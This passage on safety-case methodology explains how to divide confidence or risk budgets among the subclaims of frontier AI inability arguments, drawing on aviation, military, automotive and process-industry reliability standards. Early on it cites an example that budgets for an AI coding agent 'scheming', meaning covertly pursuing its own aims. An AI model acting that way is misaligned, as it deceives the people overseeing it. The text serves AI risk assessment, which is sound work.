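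Adding levels makes the figures extreme. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, with 99% confidence in everything at the bottom. By the product rule, confidence falls to 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, just over half at the third and under 8% at the fourth. An argument with four levels has 256 parts at the bottom, and each could have only about one chance in 5,000 of being false if the target at the top is 95%.

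Developers can also divide a limit on the probability of harm among an argument's subclaims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, do this for an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. Their top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They allow 1 in 20,000 each for harm involving human malice and for all other harm. They then split the allowance for other harm into 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and for scheming, which means that the agent covertly pursues its own aims.

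A side-claim requires each harmful scenario to go into exactly one branch, chosen by its main cause if it has several. The limits could still be added if some scenarios belonged to two branches, since double counting only makes the total too high. But a scenario that belonged to no branch would be a problem, because no limit would cover it.

The draft does not fully divide the permitted doubt. Scheming could do harm through the code in the robots or through the company's own systems, and the draft has not yet set limits for these two routes. But it claims less than 1 in 40,000 for the first route, which uses the entire allowance for scheming and leaves nothing for the second. Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed confidence in it, and the draft lists both gaps as open defects.

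These figures divide the chance of harm, not the doubt about the claims themselves. If the company wanted 95% confidence in its 1 in 10,000 claim, the two 1 in 20,000 claims and the side-claim that the branches cover everything would have to share the 5% of permitted doubt.

### Do longer arguments deserve less confidence?

Both rules appear to penalize thoroughness, since every extra claim with any doubt lowers the total. This was one reason Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either rule for general use in 2025. The results for the top-level claim were always very low and hardly reflected how the argument worked. They kept the rules for some cases, such as the chain above, and proposed other formulas for subclaims that support a conclusion in other ways. In the abstract of their report, they recommend numerical confidence as an additional tool, secondary to logical soundness and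 the search for objections.

Splitting a claim into narrower ones does not by itself add doubt, so part of the complaint is mistaken. Suppose a developer replaces one broad claim, held at 95%, with five narrower claims that are together equivalent to it. If the developer holds each of the five at 99%, their doubts add up to the same 5%. If the doubts add up to more, either the original 95% was too high or the developer has counted some doubts more than once.

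Smaller steps can also be easier to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) give the example of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. For less critical software, it lets developers check the code directly against high-level requirements. For more critical software, it adds a layer of detailed requirements in between. This requires more claims and evidence, but the two short steps can together justify more confidence than one long one.

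The opposite temptation is to leave claims out or lump them together. With a 95% target, each part needs 99.75% confidence in a twenty-part argument but only 98.33% in a three-part one. Merging claims lowers the required figure without reducing any doubt. The remedy is to give a merged claim only the combined share of doubt allotted to the claims it replaces. If three of the seven parts above were merged, the new claim would get three times 0.71% and need about 97.9% confidence.

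### Charging the side-claims

Leaving side-claims out of the budget is the easiest way to make an argument look better than it is. Suppose the developer of the seven-day case divided the 5% of permitted doubt among the three subclaims only, and reached the required 98.33% for each. If the four side-claims were at 99% each, they would add another 4% of doubt. Confidence in the claim would then be about 91%, short of the 95% target, even though every subclaim had met its own target.

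A side-claim needs a share of the permitted doubt because the conclusion does not follow without it. That share may have to be large. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt, and in the made-up figures for the seven-day case, side-claims account for 80 of the 150 points. A strong subclaim can't make up for a weak side-claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier table, a subclaim at 95% with a side-claim at 80% supports its parent claim at only about 75%.

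The same side-claim can appear in several places. An inability argument might use five tests, each of which shows a lack of ability only if the testers brought out the model's best performance. If they used the same methods for every test, and those methods were adequate either for all five or for none, this is one side-claim and should be counted once. At 1% doubt, it uses 1 percentage point of the permitted doubt. Counting it under every test would use 5 points, which is all the doubt permitted in the example. If each test needed its own methods, there are five side-claims, and each should be counted.

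The budget also needs room for premises that nobody has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby describe argument steps whose stated parts strongly suggest the conclusion without proving it. Such a step must lack a premise, and they prefer to mark the gap with a claim labelled "something missing here". On a strict reading, this unsupported claim has zero confidence, and so does every claim that depends on it. A developer who thinks that too harsh could set aside part of the budget for the gap. Reserving one of the five percentage points in the seven-day case would leave 4% for the seven known parts and raise the confidence required in each from 99.3% to 99.4%. The right size for the reserve depends on how often past arguments turned out to lack a premise, and there is almost no such record for frontier AI.

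## How engineers allocate a reliability target

An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how aviation regulators divided a safety target into shares when certifying Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that an aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours. Analysing every hazard together to check this proved too laborious, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that would be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion flight hours.

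In engineering, a series system is one that fails if any of its parts fails. An aircraft is a series system with respect to those 100 failures, since any one of them could destroy it. A conjunctive argument has the same structure because it fails if any of its claims is false. The Concorde calculation applies the sum-of-doubts rule with equal shares. If each of the 100 failures has a one in a billion chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is at most one in 10 million.

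The weak point is the number 100. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from a group of European regulators, says the figure was "assumed, arbitrarily". It gives the number as "about 100", while the FAA's version gives it as "no more than" 100. Only an upper limit guarantees the total. An aircraft with 300 such failures, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the permitted risk. The FAA can also accept a calculated probability up to three times the one-in-a-billion figure, so even 100 failures could exceed the original target.

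These gaps matter less for aircraft than they would for AI, because regulators can see how aircraft perform in service. The FAA keeps the Concorde figures because it judges that aircraft designed with them have been acceptably safe, and it does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

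A fixed limit for each part lets the maker of one system work to it without waiting for an analysis of all the others. An AI regulator could similarly assume that inability arguments have 20 parts and allow each 0.25% doubt, for a target of 95%. Developers would then gain by splitting claims, because splitting one claim into two would raise the doubt allowed from 0.25% to 0.5%. An assessor would have to watch for this, just as for merged claims under a fixed total.

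### Four rules for setting the shares

Equal shares are only one option. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military handbook on reliable electronics, states the general problem for a series system as

R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ ≥ R*,

where R* is the reliability required of the system and R₁ to Rₙ are the reliabilities required of its parts. Infinitely many sets of numbers satisfy this, so engineers need a rule for choosing one.

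Most of the rules use failure rates. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, it survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt), and in a series system the rates of the parts add up. Each rule gives part i a fraction wᵢ of the permitted rate, with the fractions adding up to one, and the rules differ only in how they set wᵢ. When λt is small, it nearly equals the probability of failure, so the same fractions can divide a doubt budget. Part i is then permitted a doubt of wᵢ × (1 − T), where T is the confidence target.

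An AI inability argument might claim that a small model cannot help a novice break into any of three systems: an online shop, a hospital's patient records, and a water company's control system. Each system has its own subclaim, and all three must be true. The confidence target for the overall claim is 95%. The figures in this example are invented.

**Equal apportionment** sets wᵢ = 1/n, so each subclaim may have 1.67% doubt. The handbook recommends it when engineers know only how many parts there are. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025), a review of the field, uses a smartphone to show the method's weakness. The screen, battery and main circuit board fail for different reasons and cannot sensibly have the same target.

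**The ARINC method**, named after the company Aeronautical Radio, Incorporated, divides the target in proportion to present failure rates:

wᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

The handbook's example has three parts that fail 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 times an hour, while the system as a whole may fail only 0.005 times an hour. Each part must therefore cut its rate by the same proportion, from a total of 0.008 to 0.005. For a subclaim, the weight is its present share of the doubt. Suppose an assessor now has 12% doubt about the shop, 6% about the hospital and 2% about the water company. The total has to fall from 20% to 5%, so each doubt has to fall by three-quarters, to 3%, 1.5% and 0.5%. (The seven-day claim's last column used this rule.)

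Proportional cuts give the largest allowance to the subclaim with the worst evidence. Engineers usually take the present failure rates from records of similar equipment, which a supplier can't easily inflate, but the present doubt about a subclaim is a judgement, often the developer's own. The rule also makes no distinction between a subclaim left in doubt by inconclusive tests and one that nobody has tested yet, although a week's work might remove most of the doubt about the second.

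**The AGREE method** dates from 1957 and takes its name from the US military's Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment. It gives more complex parts a larger share. If part i contains nᵢ components out of N in the whole system, and all the parts are equally important, then

wᵢ = nᵢ / N.

The natural equivalent for a subclaim is the number of claims and pieces of evidence beneath it. If the shop subclaim rests on two of these, the hospital on three and the water company on five, their shares of the 5% doubt are 1%, 1.5% and 2.5%. Every item at the bottom of the argument then gets 0.5%. This removes the distortion from dividing the doubt equally at each level of a diagram, but a developer can still enlarge a subclaim's share by listing its evidence in more detail.

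**Feasibility of objectives** relies on engineers' ratings of difficulty. They score each part from 1 to 10 on its intricacy, the immaturity of its technology, the time for which it must operate, and the harshness of its surroundings. Multiplying the four scores gives a number rᵢ, and

wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

In the handbook's example, a six-part system has to work for 120 hours with 90% reliability. Its guidance system scores 10, 10, 5 and 5. The product of these scores is 2,500, out of a total of 7,720 for all six parts, so the guidance system receives about a third of the permitted failures. The structure's product is 640, so it receives a twelfth.

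For a subclaim, intricacy could mean the number of steps in the reasoning, and immaturity could describe the test methods. Operating time could be how long the claim must stay true, and harsh surroundings could be the effort attackers will put into getting more out of the model. Suppose that on these four factors the shop scores 2, 3, 10 and 5, the hospital 3, 4, 10 and 5, and the water company 5, 7, 10 and 6. Multiplying each set of scores gives 300, 600 and 2,100, and dividing 5% in those proportions gives shares of 0.5%, 1% and 3.5%.

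Multiplying the scores assumes that a 10 is twice as difficult as a 5, which the scoring doesn't guarantee. But assessors can at least discuss the ratings before they have any results, and the handbook suggests that a group of engineers could settle them by voting.

| Permitted doubt | Equal | ARINC | AGREE, equal importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 1.67% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
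| Hospital records | 1.67% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Water company | 1.67% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The feasibility rule permits seven times as much doubt about the water company as ARINC does. Both answers are defensible, since ARINC starts from the assessor's current doubt, which is low, and the feasibility rule starts from the difficulty of the subject. When the two differ this much, someone should ask why the assessor has so little doubt about the subclaim that is supposedly hardest to establish. The assessor may have a good reason, such as the model failing at the first step of every industrial attack, or may be overconfident.

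*R&M Allocation and Apportionment*, a chapter of a defence manual on reliability and maintainability, supports setting less demanding targets for difficult parts. It advises against expecting a risky new item to be as reliable as an equally complex one that resembles a mature design. It also recommends leaving some margin in each item's specification to cover shortfalls, and giving targets only to items that someone can test or evaluate separately. This last condition is useful for subclaims too, because assigning a share of the doubt to a subclaim means little if no assessor can judge it apart from the rest of the argument.

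These rules give a provisional allocation. *MIL-HDBK-338B* describes allocation as approximate, a first guide to whether a design is feasible. If a part can't reach its target, the engineers change the design, reassign the shares and try again. The handbook also has a minimum-effort algorithm, which improves the least reliable parts first. Its remedies for a part that still falls short apply fairly well to inability arguments. Using better components corresponds to looking for stronger evidence, using fewer components to relying on fewer claims, running them well below their rated load to claiming less than the tests seem to show, and adding a backup to finding a second line of support.

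### Giving more doubt to less harmful errors

All four columns of the table total 5% doubt, but their expected losses differ. Suppose that the average loss would be $5 million if the subclaim about the shop were false, $50 million for the hospital and $100 million for the water company. The expected loss is the sum of each permitted doubt multiplied by its loss. It is $1.4 million with the ARINC shares, $2.6 million with equal shares, $3.3 million with AGREE and $4 million with feasibility. The feasibility rule has the largest expected loss because it puts most of the doubt on the subclaim about the water company, where an error would do the most damage.

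The full AGREE formula can correct for this. Catic, Petrovic and colleagues (2014), in *Program Support for Reliability Allocation from a Standpoint of Technical Requirements*, give it as

λᵢ = −nᵢ ln R* / (N Eᵢ tᵢ),

where tᵢ is the operating time of part i and Eᵢ is its importance, the probability that the system fails if the part does. The radio in a car has an importance near zero for the journey, and the steering has an importance of one. In terms of doubt, the formula is approximately

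permitted doubt for part i = (nᵢ / N) × (1 − T) / Eᵢ.

Dividing by Eᵢ makes sense because only some of the part's failures stop the system. If one in ten does, the part can fail ten times as often as a part whose failures all stop the system and still use the same share of the target.

For an inability argument, Eᵢ can stand for the harm that would follow if the subclaim were false, as a fraction of the worst harm in the set. The water company then has an importance of 1, the hospital 0.5 and the shop 0.05. The shares of 1%, 1.5% and 2.5% for shop, hospital and water company become:

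| Subclaim | Loss if false | Permitted doubt | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | $5 million | 20% | $1 million |
| Hospital records | $50 million | 3% | $1.5 million |
| Water company | $100 million | 2.5% | $2.5 million |
| Total | | 25.5% | $5 million |

The permitted doubts now add up to 25.5%, so confidence that all three subclaims are true could be as low as 74.5%. Reliability engineers disagree about whether the equivalent result in their field would mean that the argument had missed its 95% target. Varuvel and Pruno (2018), in *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, object that AGREE misses the required reliability whenever any part's importance is below one. Catic and colleagues found the same in a four-part example with a target of 95%, where the allocated reliabilities multiply to about 94.6%. They regard the method as accurate only when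 every part's importance is close to one.

Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation*, a consultant's guide, defends a much larger gap. In its example, four equally complex parts share a target of 90%, so each needs a reliability of 97.4%. Cutting one part's importance to 0.1 lowers its required reliability to about 74% and the product of all four to 68.4%. The guide accepts this because nine out of ten failures of that part do not harm the system. Counting only the harmful failures brings the product back to 90%.

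The disagreement is about what the target refers to. If the decision requires 95% confidence that the model can't help with any of the three attacks, harm is irrelevant and the doubts can add up to no more than 5%. If the decision requires an expected loss of no more than $5 million, the harm-weighted shares meet that limit exactly. A developer may use those shares only after restating the target as a limit on harm. Otherwise it would be claiming 95% confidence in a statement that may deserve only 74.5%.

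A limit on harm is often closer to what the decision-maker cares about, since the confidence target came from a tolerable level of harm. The 5% budget in this example would be right if every error cost $100 million. Two of the three errors cost less, so a uniform 5% is stricter than it needs to be.

Aviation regulators allow more failures where less is at stake. The FAA's limits per flight hour are about one in 1,000 for minor failures, one in 100,000 for major ones, one in 10 million for hazardous ones and one in a billion for catastrophic ones. A hazardous failure might kill or seriously injure a small number of people, while a catastrophic one normally destroys the aircraft. Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before, which would equalize expected harm across the classes only if each class were 100 times as bad as the one below it. The scale is a convention, but it prevents designers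 from allocating most of the permitted risk to the worst outcomes.

Expected losses can be added even when the subclaims are not independent, provided that two errors together do no more damage than the sum of each alone. An attacker who could disable a hospital and its water supply on the same day might well do more. If all three subclaims assume that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and they did not, all three could be wrong at once, for a loss of $155 million. One percentage point of doubt about the testing then adds as much expected loss as 31 points of doubt about the shop. Harm weighting therefore requires very high confidence in any side-claim that all the subclaims share.

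The greater danger is an error in the estimates of harm. Suppose the shop turns out to hold payment data for millions of people, so the loss would be $50 million instead of $5 million. With 20% doubt, the expected loss from that subclaim is $10 million, twice the limit for the whole argument. With an equal share of 1.67%, it would be about $0.8 million. Harm weighting allows the most doubt where the assessor expects the least harm, so it is most exposed to harms that the assessor underestimated. A developer who uses it should set the loss for each subclaim towards the high end of the plausible range and cap the doubt for any one subclaim.

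### A target divided inside a safety argument for automated driving

The rules above were designed for hardware. According to the defence manual, engineers can't apportion reliability to software in the same way, because software does not fail just because time passes and no standard method predicts its failures. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) nevertheless found a way to pass a numerical safety target down through an argument about machine-learning software for perception, the part of an automated driving system that detects cars and pedestrians.

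The top-level claim sets a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. Salay and colleagues call this limit a "risk budget" and divide it among hazardous situations, such as approaching a stopped car or turning left across traffic. Because they define the situations so that no two overlap, the shares simply add up. One share goes to a residual claim covering crashes that fit none of the listed situations. A published list of crash scenarios could help set this share, since the list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States.

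Within each situation, the limit is a product of three quantities:

how often the situation arises × how often a dangerous series of errors occurs in it × how often those errors lead to a crash.

The second quantity depends on conditions such as rain or crowded streets, so the argument divides it again. The lowest level consists of error rates that testers can measure for single frames, the snapshots that the detector processes one at a time.

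Salay and colleagues analyzed one situation, in which a detector that uses laser scans must detect a stopped car ahead. The vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second. Simulation showed that losing about half a second of braking, or five frames, could cause a crash. The tracking software keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55 during the approach.

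In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%. The crowded rate rose much more because there were so few crowded frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in one approach is then about one in 87,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these by how common each condition is gives about one in 10,000 overall. Nearly 90% of that comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in them, so the main source of risk in the argument is a shortage of test data.

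Multiplying by how often the situation arises gives a limit of 2.2 in 10 million. This limit applies to each tenth of a second of driving, so it is much looser than the aviation target, which is a similar number but applies to each hour. If there is a junction every 500 metres and a stopped car at every junction, the limit amounts to one crash in about 5,000 km. Salay and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions, so the true rate should be lower, but no regulator would accept the figure as it stands.

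These calculations work up from test results, but Salay and colleagues explain that the same formulas can also work down from a target. Their example covers one situation and leaves the residual share blank. Suppose the target allowed this situation a probability of one in 100 million for each tenth of a second, about a twentieth of the calculated figure. A dangerous series of misses could then occur in at most about one approach in 220,000. The tests would have to show that the detector misses fewer than about 6.2% of frames in both ordinary and crowded conditions, and an engineer can design a test to check this.

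Measurable failure rates made this possible. The detector makes thousands of separate decisions, and labelled data show which were wrong. Physics and simulation connect a missed frame to a crash, while weather records and traffic data show how often each condition occurs. But the result depends on misses being independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never detects, the chance of a dangerous series of misses would be at least one in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

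An inability argument has few quantities of this kind. A developer can count how often a model fails a test task, but has no steady supply of past cases for counting how often testers overlook an ability or how often a set of tasks poorly represents real attacks. Another difference is that Salay and colleagues divided a limit on crashes rather than a doubt budget. They used confidence intervals for some of the measured rates and left a systematic treatment of confidence in the rest of the argument to future work.

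## When a subclaim may be held to a lower standard

Part of a safety system can be held to a weaker requirement than the whole system if another part can do the same job. Engineers have detailed rules for this that use graded levels. Similar rules would let some subclaims of an inability argument fall well below the confidence target, but most of the subclaims discussed so far would not qualify.

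The electronics standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, and not to the equipment as a whole. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives these limits:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
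| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that have to act less than once a year on average, and the last is for those that act more often or continuously. The level also determines how rigorously engineers must manage, document and check the design. This rigour matters most for faults in software or in the specification, which the failure probabilities largely leave out. Level 4 is so demanding that some industries don't use it, although railway signalling does.

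### Sensors, logic and valves

A typical safety function has three parts in a row. Sensors detect the danger, a logic unit decides what to do, and an actuator, often a valve, does it. The function fails if any of the three fails, so their failure probabilities add up, as doubts do in a conjunctive argument. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example from the process industry:

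| Part | Chance of failure per demand | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Three pressure sensors, of which two must work | 0.000236 | 18% |
| Logic unit | 0.0000019 | 0.1% |
| Two valves, of which one must close | 0.00105 | 82% |
| Total | 0.00129 | |

The total is about one failure in 777 demands, which is level 2. Level 3 requires a total below one in 1,000, and the valves alone exceed that, so even perfect sensors and logic would not be enough to reach it. Any workable split of the target has to start from what the valves can achieve.

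The standard also caps the level that can be claimed for a function, whatever its calculated probability of failure. Lundteigen explains that without these caps, optimistic failure rates could justify a design that is too simple. If a sensor good enough for level 1 feeds a device good enough for level 2, the pair is capped at level 1. Meeting the cap does not guarantee the level, though. Three parts that each fail five times in 1,000 demands are all within level 2, but together they fail about 15 times in 1,000, which is level 1.

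Putting parts in parallel can raise the level a system can claim. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the cap allows three channels good enough for levels 1, 1 and 2 to claim level 4 together, because any one of them can do the job, so the system survives two faults.

How much a backup helps depends on how often one cause disables both parts. With the 61508 Association's formulas and data, a single valve would fail about once in 105 demands, and two valves that failed independently would both fail about once in 8,200. The example assumes that 10% of valve failures have a common cause, which means both valves would fail about once in 950 demands. Shared causes then account for nine-tenths of the remaining failure probability. The second valve makes the function about nine times as reliable, compared with nearly 80 times under full independence.

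### Two level B parts for a level D requirement

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Its levels run from A, the least strict, to D, and a further category, QM, covers parts that need only normal quality management. Designers set a level for each hazard according to how severe it is, how often the conditions for it arise and how well a driver could control it. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes "inheritance" as the normal rule: a requirement that serves others takes the highest level among them.

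Decomposition is the exception, and Azevedo, Parker and colleagues explain it with arithmetic in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the levels of two parts that share a requirement must add up to the requirement's level. Two level B parts can therefore meet a level D requirement, as can a level A part and a level C part.

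*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) quotes two conditions from the standard. The parts must be "sufficiently independent", and each "shall comply with the initial safety requirement", meaning each could do the whole job alone. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the parts are not independent enough, both keep the original level. Independence needs its own evidence, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers decomposition, has a separate clause on analysing failures that depend on one another.

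Adding levels makes sense if each level stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in failures. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000. Under IEC 61508, however, combining two independent elements of the same level raises the level by only one, and designers can't repeat the step to raise it further, according to the chip maker Microchip's *Rationale*.

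Designers use decomposition for reasons that also arise with subclaims that are hard to support. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists three: a complex part may be unable to reach a high level, reaching it may cost too much, or the part may come from a product that was not developed to the standard. Azevedo and colleagues assume for illustration that a level D part costs 50 units and a level B part 20, so two level B parts cost a fifth less than one level D part.

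The main example is an electric car in which each wheel has two brakes, an ordinary friction brake and the wheel's own motor. A wheel loses all braking only if both brakes fail, so the two can share the level D requirement for that hazard. A wheel brakes too hard or too gently if either brake applies the wrong force. A correct friction brake can't cancel a faulty motor's error, so each brake has to meet the full level for this hazard, which is A in the example.

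Subclaims that must all be true need more confidence than subclaims that could each establish the conclusion alone. Suppose a developer has a 95% target and two subclaims. If either subclaim would be enough, and they are independent, the developer needs only 77.6% confidence in each, because the chance that both are false is 0.224 × 0.224, or about 5%. If the conclusion needs both, multiplying the same two confidences gives only 60%, and subtracting both 22.4% doubts from 100% gives 55%.

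Azevedo and colleagues also deal with parts that serve more than one purpose. If two parts share a level D requirement and one of them is also the only cause of a separate level B hazard, that part can never drop below B. Likewise, if an evaluation result serves as backup for one subclaim but is the only support for another, the stricter use sets its requirement.

### Levels for claims

In *A Pragmatic Approach to Reasoning about the Assurance of Safety Arguments*, Weaver, Fenn and Kelly (2004) proposed assessing the assurance of the safety argument itself, giving levels to claims instead of components. Standards in aerospace, rail and defence prescribe stricter development processes for software at higher levels, on the assumption that it will then have fewer critical failures. Weaver and colleagues doubted this assumption, and tried their alternative on an aerospace case. Their approach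 became known as safety assurance levels.

Grading claims rather than components suits an inability argument, which has few components to certify. But a grade doesn't show how doubts accumulate across subclaims. Suppose the highest grade means 95% confidence, and a claim with that grade depends on three subclaims that inherit it and must all be true. Confidence in the claim could then be as low as 85%, or 50% with ten subclaims. When all the subclaims must be true, each one therefore needs at least its parent's grade, and a numerical confidence target higher than its parent's.

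### The 2025 formulas

The product and sum-of-doubts rules treat every group of subclaims as a conjunction. Barrett and colleagues noted in early 2025 that their discouraging results depended on this structure, and that several diverse arguments for a single claim might do better. That December, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use and published a method with a separate formula for each way subclaims can support a claim.

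Bloomfield and Rushby start from all the ways the claim could be false, which they call concerns. Each subclaim eliminates some of them, and confidence in the claim is the proportion eliminated, weighted by how likely each concern is. The formula depends on whether the subclaims eliminate the same concerns or different ones. An assessor should use it only after checking that the argument is logically sound and that every subclaim is acceptable, so a high total can't make up for a subclaim the assessor believes to be false.

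**Diverse support** means that two lines of evidence back the same claim in different ways. Their example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover instructions that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply:

doubt in the claim = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ.

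Here that is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

**Contained support** is the opposite extreme, in which one line of evidence eliminates only concerns that another has already eliminated. The weaker line then adds nothing, and confidence in the claim is that of the strongest line:

confidence in the claim = the largest of c₁, c₂, … cₙ.

Bloomfield and Rushby think this case is useful mainly as a cautious answer when nobody can show independence. That makes it quite important for AI evaluations, where independence is usually the hardest thing to show.

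**Partitioned support** divides the ground among the subclaims. Each covers its own part, with a weight wᵢ for that part's share of the concerns, and confidence in the claim is a weighted average:

confidence in the claim = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

In a cumulative chain, such as the detection, revision and withdrawal of the seven-day claim, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

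Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. The last column of the table gives the confidence each subclaim needs for the formula to yield 95%.

| Form of support | Confidence in the claim | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, sum of doubts | 55% | 98.33% each |
| All must be true, independent | 61% | 98.30% each |
| Chain, with later steps at 89% and 95% given the earlier ones | 76% | 98.30% each, given the earlier steps |
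| Partition, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% | 95% as a weighted average |
| Contained | 90% | 95% for one, no minimum for the others |
| Diverse and independent | 99.7% | 63.2% each |

The result ranges from 55% to 99.7% for the same three subclaims, so choosing the wrong form can distort it far more than an error of a few points in any of the confidences. A developer who wants to release a model also has an obvious incentive to choose the forms near the bottom of the table.

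### What diverse support costs

The 63.2% comes from solving 1 − d³ = 0.95, which gives a doubt d of 36.8% for each subclaim. An assessor therefore needs to consider each of the three arguments only somewhat more likely than not to be sound, whereas a conjunction would require near certainty in each to meet the same target.

The whole benefit comes from the three lines being independent. If they always failed together, confidence in the claim would be 63.2%, the same as for one line. If even a tenth of the doubt about each line came from one cause that would defeat all three, such as poor prompting, the chance that all three fail would rise from 5% to about 7.6%, and confidence in the claim would fall to about 92.4%.

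Independence is therefore a side-claim, together with the claim that each line, if sound, really would establish the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of the formula by confidence in the side-claim. With s for that confidence, three diverse subclaims give

confidence in the claim = (1 − d₁d₂d₃) × s.

The part in brackets can't exceed one, so s must be at least 95% for the claim to reach 95%. If s is exactly 95%, the combined subclaims would have to be certain. If s is 97%, each of the three needs 72.6% confidence. The developer can therefore hold each subclaim to a much lower standard, but must meet a demanding one for how the three lines relate to each other.

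Is the multiplication fair? In the example of the unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that confidence in the side-claim is 90%, which brings the total down from 99.5% to 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But testing alone gave 95%, so on these figures adding the static analysis has lowered the confidence, which can't be right if independence is the only thing in doubt. The multiplication treats the argument as worthless whenever the two lines are not independent. In fact, the assessor could still fall back on testing:

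0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

This fallback relaxes the requirement for independence only when at least one line is strong. If three lines are at 80% each, 78% confidence in their independence is enough for a 95% target. If they are at 63.2% each, the fallback is also 63.2%, and independence would have to be certain. The strict minimum of 95% still applies to the other part of the side-claim, that sound results from all three lines would establish the conclusion, because the assessor has no fallback if that part is false.

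### When an average is legitimate

The weighted average is the easiest formula to misuse, because it appears to let strong subclaims make up for weak ones. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the formula with two hazards. Hazard 1 alone has 60% of the weight, Hazard 2 alone has 30%, and all other cases, including both hazards at once, have 10%. Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three respective parts average to 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

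Each of these confidences applies only within its own part, unlike an ordinary confidence. A 10% doubt about a part with 60% of the weight is six percentage points of doubt about the whole claim. The other two parts add 1.5 and two points, for a total of 9.5. The formula is therefore the sum of doubts expressed in different units, and it does not reduce the total if the doubts are measured correctly.

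The earlier claim that a small model can't help a novice break into an online shop, a hospital or a water company is false if the model can help with any one of them. A developer who is 95% confident about each target could therefore have as much as a 15% chance of being wrong about the whole claim. The developer might average the three figures and report 95%, but that is only the chance of being right about one target picked at random.

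An average of ordinary confidences is correct when only one of the cases will arise. Suppose a developer will release a model with one of three sets of tools and hasn't yet chosen. It puts the chances at 60%, 30% and 10%, and its confidence in the model's inability with each set is 98%, 95% and 77%. Weighted by those chances, its confidence in the claim about the released model is 95%. The third subclaim can fall far below the target because the developer probably won't choose that set. If it does, however, its confidence drops to 77%, and the earlier average no longer justifies the lower standard.

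An average also depends on how the developer divides the argument into subclaims. In one objection that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, two equally weighted subclaims at 95% and 50% average to 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten narrower subclaims, all still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They reply that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. A simpler safeguard is to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten that replace it, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

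### Which subclaims qualify

Two evaluations of the same ability come closest to being redundant in the way a car's two brakes are. Suppose a developer tests the model on automated hacking tasks, while an outside group compares novices who have access to the model with novices who don't. Either result might be enough to support the claim that the model gives novices no significant help. Because the methods differ, a flaw specific to one, such as badly chosen tasks or unmotivated volunteers, would not affect the other.

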